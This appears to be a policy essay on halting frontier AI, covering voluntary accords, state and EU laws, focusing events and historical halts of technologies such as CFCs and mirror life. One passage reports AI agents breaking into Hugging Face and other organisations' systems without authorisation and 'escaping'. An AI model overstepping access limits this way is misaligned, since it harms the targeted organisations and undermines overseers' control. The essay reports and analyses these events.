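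A voluntary accord can prepare the way for a law by getting companies used to its requirements. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. The next year, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such plans.

An accord can also replace a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that companies can prevent regulation by voluntarily doing just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, but winning it costs 30 in organising. If companies voluntarily provide 71, the law would add only 29, so the campaign stops. The public is then slightly better off, with 71 instead of 70, provided that companies keep their promises after the campaign ends. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced toxic emissions more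 in states where environmental groups had more members, which suggests that voluntary action depends partly on the threat of a law.

In Washington, voluntary AI commitments have so far mostly replaced law. Seven companies made safety promises to President Biden in July 2023, but Congress never turned them into law. Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. The new accord fits Trump's stated preference for "self-policing". Lawmakers kept drafting bills through November, but the accord gives Trump a reason to say that a law is unnecessary. Even full compliance would not halt AI development, because a company can pass its audits and keep training more capable models.

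### What states and the European Union have passed

State legislatures and the European Union have passed binding rules for frontier AI while Congress has not.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours, give information to a new state office |
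| Illinois (enacted in 2026) | Have procedures for preventing catastrophes, similar to those in California and New York |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Test the most powerful models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft |

A company that complies with these laws may still train a model of any size, so none of them halts development. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

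The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators the power to stop frontier AI. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The act also bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, but these bans allow the underlying technology to keep developing.

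The AI Act also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no specific duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Legislators then had to add rules for such models, and these took effect in August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were to start in August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The technical standards were late, and European governments worried about competitiveness. Duties that legislators have passed can therefore still take effect years after the technology they cover appears.

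States can act faster than Congress partly because one party often controls both chambers and the governor's office, and a simple majority is usually enough to pass a bill. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that federal action "just takes too long." But one state can't stop a developer from training a model elsewhere, so states may find it easier to agree on reporting rules than on a halt.

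### Whether an accident opens the way to a law

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in the Associated Press article *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such moments focusing events. He describes them as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. They are concentrated on a place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. People who already wanted change can use these events to win attention, while their opponents try to present them as isolated mistakes.

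In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some 15 years, partly over whether federal law should preempt state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and let states keep stricter rules. The accident therefore helped Congress overcome a dispute over preemption like the one that now divides it over AI. The act required safer tankers and made companies pay more for spills, but it did not stop them from shipping oil.

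The AI incidents of summer 2026 looked like focusing events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation, and a Meta model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The incidents suggested that worse harm could follow, but they killed nobody, and most people would not have noticed them without news reports.

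Lawmakers responded mostly with proposals and investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI bills, citing agents that had escaped. Sanders cited the incidents as a reason for his proposed ban. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman asking for information. In November, House members from both parties started an AI caucus to assess future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

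The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but most of its ideas had been published in June, so the incident can't have inspired those ideas. It is hard to say how much of September's activity the incidents caused. Hindustan Times links that month's growing concern to the public warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic. With an election approaching, politicians also had their own reasons to take up a subject that worried voters.

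By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. In late September, the only AI measure it could plausibly have passed before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a broader bill that included protections for electricity customers against data centre costs. Sixty votes are therefore within reach when AI affects voters' monthly bills, but not yet when the threat is a loss of control, which voters have never experienced.

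The Associated Press notes that Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But in both cases Congress mainly spent money to help people and businesses, and the president wanted it to act. Stopping frontier AI would impose losses on a booming industry over the president's objections. A more serious accident could change his mind, or persuade enough Republicans to override him.

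A serious accident could also make Congress rush through rules designed to prevent a repeat of it. Legislators can reduce this risk by agreeing on a text beforehand, as Obernolte and Trahan have tried to do. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's emergency power before the next serious incident, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model involved at once, instead of waiting 17 months for a new law.

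## Dangerous technologies that were banned, paused or abandoned

Most of the obstacles to halting AI are old, and governments and scientists have sometimes overcome them, as when they outlawed a whole class of weapons and phased out a profitable family of chemicals. Whether these cases offer any hope for a halt to AI depends on why the halts happened and how well they held.

### Two surveys of restraint

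The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study.

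AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports that the group had investigated three such technologies by 2023: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. The main reason to doubt such cases, which he also gives, is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every other country.

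Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a much wider range of cases, including promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever their reasons. For instance, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas has described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. Some are doubtful. For example, he writes that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range at the time.

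Both surveys looked for cases of restraint rather than randomly sampling dangerous technologies, so they can show that halts happen but not how often attempts to halt a technology succeed. The six halts described below have the same limitation, so this section also describes two failed attempts.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA that can enter a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

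The people who signed the letter were among those with the most to gain. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic method, and their universities later earned about $255 million from licensing it.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter safety rules for experiments with higher estimated risk. The research had been paused for seven months, and nobody is known to have broken the pause. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

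This moratorium ended as the scientists who called for it had intended. It is weaker evidence that scientists will give up something valuable, because they lost little by waiting a few months. Asilomar's organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

### Biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963 while advising the government on arms control. He argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and would only harm itself by pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Germs also had limited military value because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making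 and stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

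The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. Almost every country has now joined, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three main sponsors, violated it on a huge scale for nearly twenty years, and the other two could not prove it.

### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

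In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died. Scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling took the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Weapons laboratories and the armed forces, which used the tests to develop new bombs, opposed a ban. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate to reject the 1963 test ban treaty.

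An informal pause in nuclear testing began in late 1958 and ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Negotiators then tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed tests underground.

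The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none of the three has broken its ban on atmospheric tests. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

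### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses grew.

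In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third each spring. In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused this loss, the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 a large review found strong evidence that CFCs were the cause, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop producing them. Governments then strengthened the treaty in several steps, and rich countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996.

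DuPont had a good commercial reason to accept this. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its sales, and it expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found a serious violation. Emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and much of the increase was traced to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

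### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. She was the only lamb to come from 277 cloned embryos, and many cloned animals died young or had severe defects. Ian Wilmut, who led the work, publicly opposed cloning people, though fertility clinics and some infertile couples stood to gain from it. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, but the United States has never passed a federal law against it, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has proved that a cloned human was born, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002 and never produced evidence.

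Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person can pass on. In 2015 a group including Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the editing tool CRISPR, asked scientists not to create children with edited genes. But in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later.

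A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable genome editing and that none expressly permitted it. Nobody has credibly reported another birth from an edited embryo since. The prohibition has survived a violation, partly because embryo screening already lets most couples at risk avoid passing on a serious genetic disease.

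### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

Scientists once saw this as an advantage. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis proposed that mirror organisms could not interact with other life. They could therefore be safe for experiments and useful in industry, where natural germs would never infect them. Research agencies paid for early steps. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded a team to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. The grant was $4 million according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger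 in the mirror*, and $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for mirror bacteria not to be built. A 299-page technical report accompanied it. The 38 signatories included Church and two recipients of the 2019 grant, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay. According to a statement from JCVI, where signatory John Glass works, they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

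The warning about mirror bacteria rests on inference, because none exist to test. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and "isn't going to survive well". Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence that the bacteria would escape immune systems is less certain. A German government committee on biological safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

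Research aimed at creating mirror bacteria seems to have stopped. Some of the scientists involved wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody was still pursuing it. Several American funders have said they will not pay for it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called on governments to define red lines well before anyone can build such an organism.

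The strongest official step came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must also report privately funded work of this kind, but according to the policy, only a new law could stop all of it. Designing organisms purely on a computer remains allowed in most cases.

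No binding international ban on creating mirror life exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written after scientists met in Singapore in late September. The scientists still disagree about how early research toward a mirror bacterium should stop. Some scientists would forbid building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to the WHO (2026). Others want one to make mirror proteins more cheaply. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror amino acid.

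Mirror life is the case most like superintelligence, because people who had worked towards it warned, before anyone had built it, that it might cause a worldwide catastrophe. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. The paper recommends that the United States commit to not building mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

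That advice is easier to accept for mirror life than for AI, because having its own mirror bacterium would not help a country defend itself against someone else's. The halt has also not been seriously tested, because most estimates put the first mirror organism at least ten years away, so few people have had to give up anything they could have built by now.

### Two warnings that failed

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, he wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. In June a committee of seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report that recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other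 nations. The report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race.

Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government a few days later that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Military officials delayed the petition, and Truman did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

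These scientists tried to halt a use of the bomb, but did not ask the government to stop making bombs. They were also divided. In a poll of 150 scientists at the same laboratory, 46 percent favoured a limited military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Officials expected the bomb to end a war that was killing thousands of people every week.

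The advice against the hydrogen bomb came much closer to asking for a halt. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October the main scientific advisory committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Oppenheimer, discussed whether the United States should respond with a rapid programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb used on Hiroshima. All eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never produce one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the weapon, and thought that any test that broke the promise could be detected.

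The military, several members of Congress, and physicists such as Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue, after a meeting where he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build one too. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

There are good reasons to doubt that the conditional pause Fermi and Rabi proposed would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as weakness. The United States never made the offer, so nobody can be sure.

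### How the cases compare with AI

The table describes each technology at the time people had to decide. Many of the entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Expected profit | Military value | Available substitute | Number of actors | Ease of checking | Visible harm | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain | Low | Safer experiments | Dozens of laboratories | Hard | None | Broad, for a short pause |
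| Biological weapons, 1972 | Very low | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for the main powers | A few states | Very hard | Little | Broad |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low | High | Underground tests | Four nuclear states | Easy | Fallout | Divided on how harmful fallout was |
| CFCs, 1987 | Moderate | Low | Nearly ready | A few dozen producers | Fairly easy | Ozone hole | Growing, strong by 1988 |
| Cloned and edited children | Low to moderate | Very low | Embryo screening, donors | Many clinics and laboratories | Hard | Defects in animals | Broad |
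| Mirror life, 2024 | Low | Doubtful | Chemically made mirror molecules | A few laboratories | Hard | None | Broad, with some dissent |
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | None | Very high | Disputed | One government | Not relevant | None yet | Divided |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Low | Very high | Large atomic bombs | Two states | Tests easy, research hard | None yet | Divided |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | High | Existing or specialised models, in part | Several companies, mostly in two states | Large sites easier, small ones hard | Cyberattacks, but no mass deaths | Divided |

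The clearest difference between the two failures and the six halts is military value. In 1945 and 1949 officials expected a weapon that could decide a war. The armed forces also valued nuclear testing, but the test ban let them continue it underground. In these cases, neither main nuclear power gave up a weapon it considered essential, and the Soviet Union kept biological weapons after promising to give them up.

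Every successful halt also left people with another way to get most of what they wanted, but having a substitute does not guarantee a halt. Oppenheimer's committee recommended more work on large atomic bombs instead of the hydrogen bomb. Truman was not satisfied, because a large atomic bomb would still be much weaker than a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

Visible harm seems to matter most when a halt has powerful opponents. Fallout helped overcome the military's objections, and the ozone hole helped overcome those of the chemical industry, but Berg and his fellow biologists paused their experiments in 1974 even though no accident had occurred. Being able to check compliance likewise matters most when someone has a strong reason to cheat. A treaty without inspections could not restrain the Soviet military, whereas the biologists needed no inspectors. Involving only a few actors does not ensure a halt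 either, since a single government decided to use the atomic bomb.

Attempts to halt a technology also succeed more often when experts agree that it is dangerous, though experts may agree because the technology is easier to halt. Experts find it easier to agree that a technology is dangerous if they and their employers lose little by saying so.

The table doesn't show who controlled the work. Berg and Adamala could stop their own experiments and influence the few others who could do similar work. Franck and Oppenheimer could only advise a government that owned the bombs. Korzekwa found that scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small and a few prestigious people set its standards. The heads of AI companies can stop their own laboratories, as Berg could, but their field is no longer small, and each of them would give up far more by stopping than a few months of experiments.

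AI therefore has the features that make a halt difficult. Its potential profits are larger than those of any of the eight technologies, governments expect it to be militarily important, and experts disagree about the danger. But large-scale AI training is easier to detect than work on biological weapons.

The scope of a halt also matters. Most successful halts removed a dangerous part of a technology and let the rest continue. Biologists could still edit genes, for example, and people could still use refrigerators. A ban on superintelligence that left existing models in use would be similar, at least in principle. A halt to all frontier AI development would take away the main product that AI companies are competing to improve.

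### What so few cases can show

Eight cases, only two of them failures, are too few to establish which features cause success. Suppose seven irrelevant, independent features were each present in exactly two of the eight cases. A given feature would have a 1 in 28 chance of matching the two failures, but the chance that at least one of the seven would match them is about 22 percent. The pattern for military value is believable mainly because there is an obvious reason for it.

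The cases also influenced each other. Berg signed both the 1974 letter and the 2015 appeal on gene editing, and supporters of a halt to mirror life returned to Asilomar for a meeting in 2025. Biologists may have developed a habit of restraint that computer scientists lack. If so, three or four of the six halts partly reflect the customs of one profession.

One objection to these examples is that the halted technologies were never worth much. This objection is strong for mirror life and fair for cloning. Nuclear weapons were better deterrents than biological weapons, and CFCs had replacements. But the Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to run an enormous secret programme, so their lack of value was not obvious to everyone. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, also warns against assuming after every halt that the technology must have been useless. Some governments held back because of treaties,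 public pressure or real concern about the risks, and a technology's value can't be demonstrated if nobody develops it.

Korzekwa writes that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new American nuclear plants from about 1970. Builders therefore learned less about making them cheaply, and the high cost became a further reason not to build them. He thinks AI is a greater temptation than nuclear power or geoengineering because its developers will find it easier to capture its value.

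Another objection is that halts do not last. The Soviet Union ended the informal pause in nuclear testing after less than three years. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, a subject that had been close to taboo. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, according to Korzekwa. But a halt can end without having failed. The recombinant DNA pause ended because scientists had agreed on safety rules, and a moratorium on AI might end the same way.

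A more serious problem in applying these cases to AI is that most of the halts could work despite some cheating. The illegal CFCs from China did limited damage before scientists detected them, and He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a halt that was 99 percent effective might still fail completely. Korzekwa makes the same point by contrasting AI with nuclear waste, where two power plants are about twice as bad as one. Of the eight cases, mirror life is the only one where a single violation could so clearly be catastrophic, and its halt is two years old.

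People may nevertheless underestimate how often halts succeed, because weapons that were built are easier to remember than weapons that were only planned. Maas mentions Teller's plan for a 10,000-megaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Few people have heard of the plan because nobody built the bomb. Suppose societies tried to halt 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. If historians later remembered 90 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes, they would count 45 failures and 10 successes, and conclude that halts work only 18 percent of the time. A researcher who searched the same records only for examples of restraint would find the 10 successes and none of the failures.
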